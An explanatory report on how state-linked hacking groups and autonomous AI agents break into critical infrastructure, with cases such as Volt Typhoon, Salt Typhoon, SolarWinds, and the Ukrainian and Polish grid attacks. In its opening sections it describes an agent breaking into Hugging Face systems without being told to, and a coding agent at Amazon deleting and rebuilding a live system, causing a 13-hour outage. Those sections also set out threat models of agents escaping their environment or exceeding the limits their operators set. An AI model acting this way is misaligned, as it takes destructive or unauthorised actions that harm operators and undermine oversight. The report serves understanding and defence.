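# Advanced persistent threats and autonomous AI agents: how each breaches critical systems

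## What is an advanced persistent threat, and what is an autonomous AI agent?

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded organisation, usually linked to a state, that picks its targets and pursues them for months or years. An autonomous AI agent is software in which an AI model uses tools in a loop and chooses its own next steps toward a goal. Both can break into critical systems, meaning systems whose failure would endanger lives, essential services or national security, and both go through much the same stages to do so. The people behind an APT always intend the break-in, whereas an agent may break in because people want it to or as an unplanned step in an ordinary task its owner gave it.

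### The meaning of "advanced", "persistent" and "threat"

The usual reference definition, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can attack a target by several routes, including computer attack, physical access and deception. These capabilities make the threat "advanced", and they do not require exotic tools. Moran (2011), writing in the computing magazine *;login:*, attributed the sophistication of these attackers to their logistical organisation rather than their technology.

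Under the NIST definition, "persistent" means that the adversary keeps working toward the same goals for a long time, changes its methods when defenders push back, and tries to keep as much contact with the target as those goals require. Defenders who remove such an intruder should expect it to try again by another route.

The "threat" in "advanced persistent threat" is an adversary with objectives, not a flaw in a program or a piece of malicious code. According to NIST, these objectives are typically to steal information continually, to undermine or impede critical parts of an organisation's mission, or to get into position to do these things later. Security agencies call this last objective pre-positioning, and it is the main concern about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group found in the networks of American utilities.

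The definition doesn't mention states, but people commonly use the term for hackers who work for them. When NIST itself announced guidance on state-sponsored hackers, it described nations employing highly skilled teams against other countries and gave "advanced persistent threat" as another name for them. The mismatch stems from how the term originated.

### Where the term came from

In the early 2000s, the US military noticed intrusions into its networks that were more sophisticated than the vandalism and petty crime it routinely blocked. Howard recounts in the podcast episode *APT (noun)* that the military traced them to the Chinese government and gave them a classified code name, Titan Rain. The Air Force later wanted help from its contractors, but many of their staff had no security clearance and couldn't be told the classified details. Greg Rattray, a colonel at the Air Force's information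 warfare centre, coined "advanced persistent threat" while preparing an unclassified briefing for the contractors' security and information chiefs, so that the two sides could discuss how these intrusions differed from one-off hacking. Bejtlich (2020) reports in *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent Threat* that Rattray confirmed the year as 2007, although most histories date it to 2006.

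The phrase "advanced persistent threat" started as a euphemism for one country's spies. It reached the security industry around 2010. Computerworld's *What is an 'Advanced Persistent Threat,' anyway?* noted that vendors adopted it after Google disclosed that intruders had stolen its intellectual property. The wider public learned of it in February 2013, when Mandiant, an American firm that investigates breaches, published a report on a group it called APT1.

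Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) counted 141 organisations in 20 major industries that one group had compromised since 2006. The group kept its access for an average of 356 days across the 91 victims for which Mandiant could measure it, and for four years and ten months in the longest case. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. Mandiant inferred that the group had at least dozens and perhaps hundreds of operators, who would have needed linguists, malware authors, industry experts to turn requests into tasks, and people to handle finances and shipping.

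The report also named a culprit, Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army in Shanghai. The evidence was circumstantial but extensive. In 97% of the 1,905 remote sessions that Mandiant observed, the operators used Shanghai addresses and systems set to simplified Chinese, and the unit's mission, resources and location all matched those of the intruders. Mandiant called government sponsorship "likely". The only alternative it acknowledged, which it thought far-fetched, was that a second secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. China's defence ministry had said a month earlier that accusing its military without conclusive evidence was unprofessional and groundless. McWhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, wrote that the company published anyway because, without a solid link to China, observers could go on dismissing such intrusions as uncoordinated or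 merely criminal.

Howard found that pundits had since applied the label to any group that lingers undetected in a network, whether for espionage, crime or protest. At a security conference in March 2026, Robert Lipovsky, a researcher at the security company ESET, proposed retiring the label (Shipley, 2026, *Researcher Says "APT" Label No Longer Reflects the Threat Landscape*). He argued that many state groups now use the same off-the-shelf malware as criminals, while some criminal groups match or surpass the weaker state ones. This is a good argument against treating "APT" as a measure of skill, but a weaker one against the NIST definition, which also depends on a group's objectives and its repeated pursuit of them.

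### APTs and other attackers

Schneier (2011), in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, distinguished an APT from an ordinary criminal by how each chooses a target. A criminal who wants a thousand credit card numbers does not care whose they are, so a company is fairly safe if its defences are better than most. An APT wants something that one particular organisation has, so that organisation needs defences good enough to keep this attacker out, however they compare with everyone else's. The distinction is less clear than it was in 2011, because extortion gangs now pick victims who can pay and, according to Lipovsky, as reported by Shipley, some groups mix espionage and theft in the same operation.

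Activists also choose their targets, but they do so because of what the target stands for. Unlike spies, they generally want the result to be seen, such as a defaced website, a leak or a service knocked offline. An insider, such as an employee or contractor who turns against the organisation, begins with a working password and knowledge of where things are, which an outside group may spend months acquiring. The categories can overlap, since a state may recruit an insider or pose as an activist.

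Security planners record such distinctions in a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would attack. A regional hospital's threat model might centre on a gang that wants a ransom, and a telephone company's on a foreign intelligence service that wants call records, so the two organisations would spend their money differently.

### What an AI agent is

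Official descriptions mostly agree on the parts of an AI agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agent as built around an AI model that interprets the situation, makes decisions and takes actions. This is typically a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The agent also has external tools, external data, memory and some means of planning.

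The model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out what it writes. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a cycle in which the model uses its goal and the contents of memory to plan a next step. It then issues a structured request to a tool, such as a search, a calculation or a command to another program. The tool returns a result, which is added to memory and used to plan the next step. The cycle repeats until the model determines that the goal is met or someone stops it.

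An AI agent differs from an ordinary script in that it chooses its own steps. To email a sales team last month's total, a programmer could write a script that opens a certain file on the first of the month, adds up the fourth column and sends the sum. If a colleague renames the file, the script fails; if a colleague inserts a column, it may send a wrong number without warning. An agent gets only the request. It might look in the shared folder, open a file with an unfamiliar name, see two columns that could hold sales, compare both with the previous month's report, pick one and send the total. Because nobody specified those steps in advance, nobody can be sure what they will be. If the folder is locked, the agent might ask for access, or it might look for a copy somewhere the agent's owner never meant it to look.

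Sources disagree on how much freedom makes an agent "autonomous". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes systems that act "without human intervention", whereas Li and Zhu keep people involved, with the agent handling routine matters and deferring to them on risky ones. It makes more sense to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, as Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) do in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*. At the lowest of their five levels, a system gives a fixed output for a fixed input. In the middle, it uses tools according to preset logic. At the highest, it plans, acts and learns continuously on open-ended problems, and its behaviour is harder to predict or audit.

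### Who is attacking when an AI is involved

News reports often use "AI cyberattack" for very different events. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use, in which a human attacker directs an AI system to cause harm, from cases in which the system acts outside human direction. Malicious use can be divided further by how much of the work the person hands over to the AI, which gives three cases.

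| Case | Who chooses the target | Who chooses the steps | Is there a human attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an assistant | A person | A person, who asks the AI for help with single tasks | Yes |
| Directed agent | A person or group | Largely the agent | Yes |
| Undirected agent | The agent, in the course of some other task | The agent | No |

A hacker uses AI as an assistant when a chatbot translates a message or explains an error, and as a directed agent when the hacker names a company and leaves the AI to find a way in. The boundary between the two is blurred because a person can approve every step, some steps or none. An undirected agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There is no human attacker in such a case, but people still gave the agent a task, tools and a connection to the outside world.

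An AI agent can cause harm that nobody ordered without breaking into a system. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. The agent already had access to the system, so this was an accident by an authorised user rather than an intrusion.

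The same researchers used the Diamond Model, a standard template for profiling intruders, to write two threat models for AI acting outside human direction. In the first, an agent escapes the environment it started in and gathers resources for itself. In the second, an agent legitimately deployed by an institution pursues its goal beyond the limits its operators intended. In June 2026, the researchers judged that AI systems already had the abilities needed for the second, and they gave it priority.

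### The stages of an intrusion

Whoever the attacker is, a break-in to a large network usually happens in stages. It begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns who works at the target, which suppliers it uses and which of its systems can be reached from the internet. The next stage is initial access, the first foothold in the network. The attacker may gain it through a software flaw, a stolen credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer) or social engineering (deceiving a person into giving access).

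According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access rights but need higher ones to achieve their objectives. Gaining those higher rights is called privilege escalation. The first machine they reach is also seldom the one they want, so they move to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Persistence means arranging to keep access after a restart, a changed password or the discovery of one entry route. The final stage is the intrusion's purpose, theft or disruption. The order is loose, since intruders may establish persistence within minutes of arriving and repeat the middle stages as often as they need to.

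Professionals describe these stages in two main vocabularies. The older is the "kill chain", a military term that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin adapted to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, written for the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Their chain has seven phases: reconnaissance; weaponization, or putting malicious code into a deliverable form; delivery; exploitation, when the code runs; installation of a lasting back door; command and control, when the intruders operate the machine remotely; and actions on objectives. They called it a chain because an attack that fails at any one phase fails altogether. In their example, defenders block an email carrying a zero-day, an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Three months later the intruders return with an attack on the same flaw, packaged differently, which gets past the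 earlier block but is stopped at a later phase.

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that attackers have no inherent advantage, because every repeated habit gives defenders another chance. This best fits the attacks they studied, from 2004 to 2010, most of which arrived as malware in emails, on websites or on USB sticks. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password skips several links of the chain. Hutchins and colleagues also stressed that once APT malware had connected, it needed a person's "hands on the keyboard" to operate it, a job an AI agent can now do.

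The newer vocabulary is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary behaviour grounded in real-world observations. It sorts behaviour into tactics, the reasons for an action, and techniques, the ways of doing it. MITRE currently lists 15 tactics for office and cloud networks, one more than before April 2026, when, as MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) record, it split "defense evasion" into hiding from defenders and breaking their tools. The vocabularies match up roughly like this:

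| Stage in plain words | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparation | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Reconnaissance, resource development |
| Initial access | Delivery, exploitation | Initial access, execution |
| Persistence | Installation, command and control | Persistence, command and control |
| Privilege escalation | No phase of its own | Privilege escalation, credential access |
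| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Discovery, lateral movement |
| Theft or disruption | Actions on objectives | Collection, exfiltration, impact |
| Concealment throughout | No phase of its own | Stealth, defense impairment |

ATT&CK is based on observations of human intruders, but it has also been used for AI. The AI company Anthropic sorted the AI misuse it had observed into the earlier, 14-tactic version and found 13,873 actions, with some in every tactic. The count does not separate what an AI did from what its user could have done alone.

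### Critical systems, office IT and operational technology

Many critical systems are ordinary information technology (IT), such as the systems that hold a telephone company's customer and call records, a hospital's patient files or a defence ministry's email. Others depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. A water company uses IT to send bills and OT to open valves and dose chemicals. An intruder in the billing system can steal data or stop payments, while an intruder in the OT could cut off the water or make it unsafe.

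OT is also harder to protect by the usual means. The equipment may run for decades, and an operator cannot halt a power station for every software update, so known flaws stay unfixed for years. Isolation used to compensate for this, but many plants now connect their OT to the office network for monitoring and remote maintenance. An intruder who deceives one office worker may then be able to reach the machinery by lateral movement, though damaging it also requires knowledge of the particular plant.

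MITRE keeps a separate ATT&CK catalogue for industrial control systems, the core of OT. According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), it covers 14 groups, compared with 178 in the catalogue for office and cloud networks. Some of that gap may exist because many plants record little of what happens on their control networks. In the same release, MITRE added campaigns against US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

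## How do state-linked groups get into critical systems and stay there?

State-linked groups usually enter a critical system through a flaw in internet-facing equipment, a stolen credential, a deceptive email or a trusted supplier. They stay by behaving like the people who run the network, so that their accounts and tools raise no alarm. Most want information, but Volt Typhoon appears to be holding its access in reserve for a war, and Russian groups have used their access to switch off equipment.

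### How Volt Typhoon got in

Microsoft and the security agencies of five English-speaking countries first described Volt Typhoon publicly in May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's intrusions from mid-2021, on the US mainland and on Guam, where the US has large military bases. The fullest public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and several partners. The American agencies investigated break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations and found signs that the group had kept footholds in some networks for at least five years, which would date the earliest break-ins to 2019 or before.

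The group studied each target at length before breaking in. It learned the network's layout, its security measures, its users' habits and its administrators' names, which helped it imitate normal behaviour. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours, when a log-in might have set off an alert. Defenders had little chance of noticing the research, because much of it consisted of web searches and queries to public search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices, and these searches send no traffic to the target's network.

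Volt Typhoon mostly got in by exploiting flaws in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, firewalls and the virtual private network (VPN) gateways that staff use to connect from home. It often used publicly available attack code for known flaws, though it was also skilled at finding zero-days. At one victim, it probably got in through an unpatched firewall. From there it could connect over the victim's own VPN, as a remote employee would.

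Defenders missed this stage partly because they were not watching the equipment. Mandiant noted after its 2025 investigations that edge devices typically lack the monitoring that organisations put on ordinary computers. The group also relayed its connections through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, many too old to receive security updates, so its traffic seemed to come from ordinary broadband customers.

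Volt Typhoon next looked for an administrator's password. It often exploited a second flaw to raise its privileges, and it sometimes found credentials on the device it had broken into. One victim's unpatched firewall held the credentials of a domain administrator, an account that controls every computer and user in an office network. With an account like that, the group could reach the domain controller, the server that checks everybody's password, and copy its database of accounts and scrambled passwords. The group probably unscrambled the passwords on its own computers, where the victim couldn't detect it, and got working log-ins for much of the organisation that would look the same in the records as those of the real users.

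### Living off the land

Inside a network, Volt Typhoon rarely used malware and instead worked with the administrative tools already on the machines, a practice called living off the land. Antivirus software mainly looks for malicious files, and the group left few. An intruder running a built-in program leaves much the same record as an administrator running it, so a defender can tell them apart only by knowing who should be running it, where and when. Defenders need good records for this and someone to read them, but the group selectively deleted logs that showed its presence. Some of the victims were small organisations with limited security that served larger companies or important locations.

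Living off the land takes time. According to industry reports that CISA cites, the operators sometimes seemed to experiment, adjusting a command and trying it again. They also studied how people used the network. At one victim, they extracted records of successful log-ins, apparently to see who normally signed in and when.

Once Volt Typhoon had valid accounts, it did very little except return for new ones. Staff change passwords and leave jobs, so a stolen account database goes out of date. The group probably copied the database from three domain controllers at one organisation over four years, and twice in nine months at another. At one victim it targeted an administrator's browsing history, then returned about four months later for the passwords saved in the same browser. Between visits defenders had almost no activity to detect, and removing malware would not have evicted an intruder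 who relied on valid log-ins.

### From the office network to the waterworks

CISA and its partners traced one Volt Typhoon intrusion, at a water utility, most of the way from office IT to operational technology (OT). The group entered over the VPN with an administrator's credentials and moved through the network for nine months. It reached a file server, a domain controller and eventually a server for managing virtual machines, which was adjacent to the OT. Connections saved in a remote-access program on that server potentially gave the group access to water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices.

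The utility's own staff presumably used those connections for routine maintenance, so each step of the route would have looked to defenders like an administrator going from one machine to the next.

Elsewhere the group tested whether OT equipment still accepted the manufacturer's default passwords. In one confirmed compromise, it got into a control system and was in a position to enter a second. The agencies thought such access could let it disrupt energy and water controls or the cooling of server rooms, but they described no case in which it had done so.

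CISA, the NSA and the FBI concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning for a crisis or war with the United States. They inferred this from the group's behavior and its targets. After collecting passwords, it mostly explored and went quiet, whereas a spy would be expected to copy business records and correspondence. The documents it did collect from one file server included diagrams of control systems, relays and switchgear, which are most useful to someone planning to interfere with that equipment. A small water utility also has few secrets that would interest a foreign intelligence service.

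Bamber and Shelley recount that Microsoft reached a similar view in 2023, but with only medium confidence and about a narrower aim, cutting communications between the United States and Asia. The later evidence from the utilities makes the case considerably stronger, but it shows only preparation. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether or when Beijing would order an attack. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China wants leverage in peacetime as well as the means to cause havoc in a conflict. If so, the access is useful to China even if it never carries out an attack.

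The FBI disrupted Volt Typhoon's main network of hijacked routers in the winter of 2023–24. The official account since then comes from *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, published in April 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from nine other countries. The agencies believe that most China-linked groups now hide behind such networks, that several groups may share one, and that the operators constantly replace the devices. Traffic usually leaves the network through a device in the target's own region. A list of known bad addresses, long a basic defence, therefore goes out of date quickly and may never have included the address an attacker is using. The agencies named Volt Typhoon as a user of these networks but did not estimate how many footholds it still has.

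### How long intruders go unnoticed

Five years is far longer than the usual dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, gives a global median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities. The overall figure is low partly because so many intruders are criminals, and those who demand a ransom reveal the intrusion themselves.

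Mandiant attributed the rise in dwell time largely to long espionage and North Korean operations, in which intruders often hid in edge devices. True dwell times for espionage are probably longer, because investigators can measure them only for detected intrusions.

The same data suggest that Volt Typhoon's way in is common. Exploiting a software flaw was the most frequent way to gain initial access for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions. In the previous edition, stolen credentials came second, at 16%, and email phishing third, at 14%. These percentages cover one company's investigations for clients who could afford them, so small utilities are likely to be under-represented.

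### Espionage through telecoms networks and a trusted supplier

Other state campaigns have used similar access for different purposes. The table compares an ongoing espionage campaign, an intrusion through a software supplier and three attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

| Campaign | Time inside | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon (China) | Active since at least 2021 | At least 200 American organisations, and 80 countries, by the FBI's count in August 2025 | Theft of call records and some private communications |
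| SolarWinds (Russia) | About 15 months from the break-in at the supplier to discovery | Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered software; the intruders exploited nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Theft of emails and documents |
| Ukraine, December 2015 (Russia) | More than six months | Three regional electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
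| Ukraine, December 2016 (Russia) | Probably months | One transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of the capital without power for about an hour |
| Ukraine, October 2022 (Russia) | Up to three months in the control system | One electricity company, which investigators did not name | An outage of undisclosed size |

Salt Typhoon targets the large routers that carry traffic for telephone and internet companies. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued jointly, describes how the group changes a router's settings so that it can return, then uses the trusted links between providers to move into other companies' networks. Volt Typhoon uses hijacked routers to get into networks or to hide, while Salt Typhoon can target a router for the communications that pass through it.

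Chinese intelligence could combine the data the group steals with data from hotels and transport companies to follow its targets around the world and identify their contacts. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the intruders had obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and had copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

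None of this seems to have required unusual methods. NSA and its partners found that the group had considerable success with flaws that were already public, and they had not seen it use any zero-days. Some of its techniques made its actions look in a router's records as if they came from inside the network. The agencies also admitted that they still lacked critical information about how the group first gets in. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned four years earlier that poor security in the national telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation.

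The SolarWinds intruders reached their targets through a supplier. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks. The intruders broke into the company in September 2019, and from March 2020 its customers were installing Orion updates that contained a back door. The updates came through the usual channel with the company's genuine digital signature, so customers who followed the standard advice to update promptly exposed themselves to the intruders.

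The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, which made it harder to link to the update. The intruders then pursued only a few of the networks open to them, so fewer people might notice something odd. FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own tools.

### Cutting the power in Ukraine

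In 2015, intruders used emails with malicious attachments to enter the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, and stole the credentials that staff used to reach the control systems. On 23 December, after more than six months of preparation, they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at many substations. They also damaged equipment that let the control rooms communicate with the substations. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the distributors had to work without full remote control for much longer.

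The attack a year later took less manual work to carry out. The intruders' malware could send commands directly to grid equipment in the industrial protocols it used, and it opened breakers at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. Dragos, an American industrial security company, later concluded that the intruders had also hoped to cause physical damage when the power was restored. Part of the malware was meant to disable protective relays, the devices that cut the current when a fault threatens the equipment, but it failed because of a programming mistake.

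In 2022 the intruders used living-off-the-land techniques against the grid itself. They got into a system that hosted a utility's control software. On 10 October, a day of Russian missile strikes across Ukraine, they used the software's own functions to open breakers. Mandiant, which investigated, thought this approach had reduced the time and effort needed to prepare the attack. In April of that year, Ukrainian defenders had stopped an attempted attack that used a new version of the 2016 malware.

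### Why reaching the machinery is not enough

The intruders who attacked Ukraine's power grid could open breakers, but in three attempts over seven years they are not known to have caused a blackout lasting days. This is partly because of the equipment. Office computers are much alike from one organisation to the next, but a power station or waterworks may have controllers from several makers and decades, which engineers have programmed for that one site. A pump may appear on the screen only as a number. To produce a planned effect, an intruder has to know what the pump does, what state the process is in, and how the staff and safety equipment will respond. Relays cut off overloaded lines, relief valves let out excess pressure regardless of the computers' commands, and people can run many plants by hand.

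Damaging a process takes more knowledge than stopping it, and keeping it stopped takes still more. That would help explain why Volt Typhoon stole engineering diagrams and why it has been patient, since an intruder who may not need the access for years has time to learn how the plant works.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company that seems to have been a target of opportunity. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national incident-response teams, judged the attacks purely destructive and compared them to arson. The report covers every target except the smaller heat and power plant.

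The intruders got into the farms through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several. The intruders then disabled the controllers that connect each farm to the local grid operator, in many cases after logging in with a default password. The sabotage was at least partly automated. It went through the devices in order of network address and stopped when it failed on one.

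The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. CERT Polska thought the intruders had enough access to put generation at risk. It reported that even losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Between March and July, intruders stole credentials from the larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders were in its network again late in the year. CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people, though an interest in industrial systems in both periods suggested they were. By December the intruders controlled the accounts that govern the whole office network, and they used those accounts to distribute a wiper, malware that destroys data. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but another security program detected it altering decoy files set up to reveal tampering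 and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. A second attempt that day with a modified version also failed.

The intruders had more success at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route. From one of the wind farms, they entered a private mobile data network that the grid operator ran to communicate with its equipment. A controller at the heat plant was on the same network. It still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's OT. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had taken this route, but it found similar arrangements at other Polish companies and believes they are common abroad.

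The intruders explored the plant's systems for a week, including Christmas Day. On the morning of December 29, they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. At around seven, the steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. About half an hour later, the operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups, while the intruders were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

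The intruders were able to stop a turbine after a week of study, but some of their other attempts failed. They never got past the plant's firewall, and they couldn't connect to a set of motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete, according to CERT Polska. Backups and the operators' quick response limited the effect of the steps that succeeded.

Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the plant's managers at first assumed an engineer had caused the stoppage by mistake and reported it for information only. CERT Polska looked further because it knew about the other attacks. By then much of the evidence was gone, because resetting the controllers had erased their logs and the intruders had wrecked the device they came in through. Other plants may well have mistaken deliberate stoppages for ordinary faults, which would make the public record of attacks on OT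 incomplete.

### Attribution and denial

Attribution means working out who is behind an attack. Investigators compare the servers and hijacked devices that intruders use, their code, their working habits and their choice of victims. Any of this evidence can mislead, because groups share tools and can imitate one another.

In the Polish case, investigators agreed on the country but disagreed about the group. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of Static Tundra, a group that had never been publicly tied to a destructive attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts link Static Tundra to Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB. ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence, which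 is separate from the FSB, over Sandworm's operations, including the attacks of 2015 and 2016.

CERT Polska saw some resemblance to Sandworm's malware but considered it too slight to show who was responsible. It could not link a second wiper, used on the manufacturing company, to any group because a language model had probably written most of the code, which had no distinctive features. Its own attribution relies on the infrastructure the attackers used, which is better evidence than a vague likeness between programs but would be weaker if two Russian services shared the same devices.

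Governments increasingly link the Chinese groups to named companies. The NSA and its partners linked Salt Typhoon's activity to three companies, which they said supply China's military and its Ministry of State Security. NCSC-UK reported evidence that Chinese security companies build and run the networks of hijacked devices. Its example was Integrity Technology Group, which managed a network of more than 200,000 infected devices in 2024. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI seized the domains of two hacking platforms. Court papers attributed the platforms to a group called QTFY, whose members worked for a company in Nanjing. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

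An accusation against a named company is more specific than one against a country, so it is easier to check. A judge authorised the seizures in the QTFY case, but on the government's evidence and without a trial at which the accused could respond. The public case for attributing Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state is weaker. In the 2024 advisory, the agencies made that attribution without naming a company or military unit, and readers must rely largely on the agencies' access to the victims' networks and on the number of governments that endorsed the finding.

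China denies all of these accusations. In April 2024 its foreign ministry said that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang with no state backing. That doesn't fit well with an intruder who spends years in a water utility without asking for money. Beijing also rejected the American claims about QTFY, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

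Chinese critics have a better argument against one recent accusation. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a congressional investigation into three state-owned Chinese carriers that had kept equipment and connections in the United States. One carrier's network appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. In *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), experts interviewed by the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* replied that such claims reflect a misunderstanding of how global communications work. Internet traffic does cross many companies' networks on its way to a server, and a carrier on the route may not know what it is carrying. The objection doesn't address the separate evidence about the three companies that the NSA and its partners named.

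## How do state-linked groups deceive people to get access?

State-linked groups send phishing messages written for a few specific people, build relationships under false identities, and pose as recruiters or job applicants. One unidentified attacker volunteered on a software project for more than two years to win its owner's trust. These methods are all forms of social engineering. They take a lot of skilled work, but the intruder gets access from someone entitled to grant it, which is harder to notice than a break-in. Criminals use many of the same methods, so deception alone does not point to a state.

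### Why intruders target people

Intruders can log in with valid credentials if they trick an employee into typing a password into a false sign-in page, or trick a company into hiring them and creating an account for them. Defenders then have the same trouble they had with Volt Typhoon, telling a real user from someone acting as one. Exploiting a software flaw, by contrast, makes a program misbehave, which a security tool may notice. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) links dwell times of more than a year to intruders who often prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware.

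Filters are also less effective against conversations. They can inspect a link or an attachment, but the first weeks of a long deception may contain nothing harmful. Mandiant found that automated controls are much worse at stopping attacks in which a live person guides the conversation than at stopping ordinary phishing emails.

Some targets have no corporate network to break into. A government that wants to read an exile's email needs the password to a personal account, and the easiest way to get it may be to trick the exile into revealing it.

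### Tailored phishing

A phishing message leads its reader to a fake sign-in page or a malicious file. Criminals often send such messages in bulk, whereas a state group may choose a few dozen people and write to them about their field.

In October 2022, hackers sent Human Rights Watch staff an invitation in the format that a think tank normally used. People in this line of work regularly receive such invitations, and the hackers took advantage of that. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International's Security Lab identified 18 other targets of the same campaign. The hackers got into the email and other sensitive data of at least three of them: a correspondent for a major American newspaper, a women's rights defender in the Gulf, and a refugee advocate in Lebanon. Human Rights Watch attributed the campaign to APT42, an Iranian group also known as Charming Kitten.

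According to Mandiant, another Iran-linked group read old emails in inboxes it had already compromised to learn how its victims handled password resets, then imitated the process to obtain accounts with higher privileges.

Tailored phishing can also be quick. The day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a group with suspected links to China was sending emails about the war to Middle Eastern governments and diplomats. Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026) describes similar campaigns by groups with suspected ties to Belarus, Pakistan and Hamas. Several of these groups wrote from government accounts they had probably stolen, including one at Iraq's foreign ministry. Checking the sender's address, as security training recommends, would not expose such an email, because the address is genuine.

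### Months of rapport under a false identity

APT42 often spends days or weeks on harmless conversation before it tries anything malicious. Mandiant's *APT42* (2022) describes how, between March and June 2021, the group took over the email account of someone at an American think tank and used it to approach Middle East researchers, US officials working on Iran policy, a former Iranian official and senior members of an opposition group.

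The group posed to its first target as a well-known American journalist who wanted an interview. It corresponded with the target for 37 days before sending a link to a fake sign-in page. During the operation, the group got past the second log-in check on some accounts and opened files about Iran in one organisation. It also deleted a message it had sent from a stolen account so the owner would not find it.

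A researcher who has spent a month discussing an interview expects to receive a link about it. Refusing to open the link would also mean accusing a courteous acquaintance of fraud. The offer of an interview appeals to people who write about public policy because they generally want journalists to ask their opinion.

Proofpoint's *I Knew You Were Trouble* describes the longest published case, in which an Iran-aligned group posed for years on social media as a fictitious woman, "Marcella Flores", to reach an employee of an aerospace defence contractor. In June 2021 the group tried to infect the employee's computer with malware that would collect and send out sensitive information. The group often targets small contractors as a way into larger ones, which may explain why it put so much effort into one person.

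Iranian groups also impersonate real people, so a suspicious target who looks up the sender finds a genuine biography. In mid-2025 a suspected Iranian group wrote to academics posing as two American policy experts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UNK_SmudgedSerpent Targets Academics With Political Lures*. Some targets are security experts themselves. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) lists Israeli cyber security specialists and computer science professors among the people one group approached.

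The practice has continued despite publicity. In February 2026, APT42 began writing to people at an American think tank, posing as the head of research at a British one. Proofpoint found that the group continued after the war began and tried to steal a password on 8 March. In July, KELA (2026), an Israeli security company, described an ongoing APT42 operation against senior defence and government officials in which even the tenth message often contained nothing malicious.

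### False job offers and false employees

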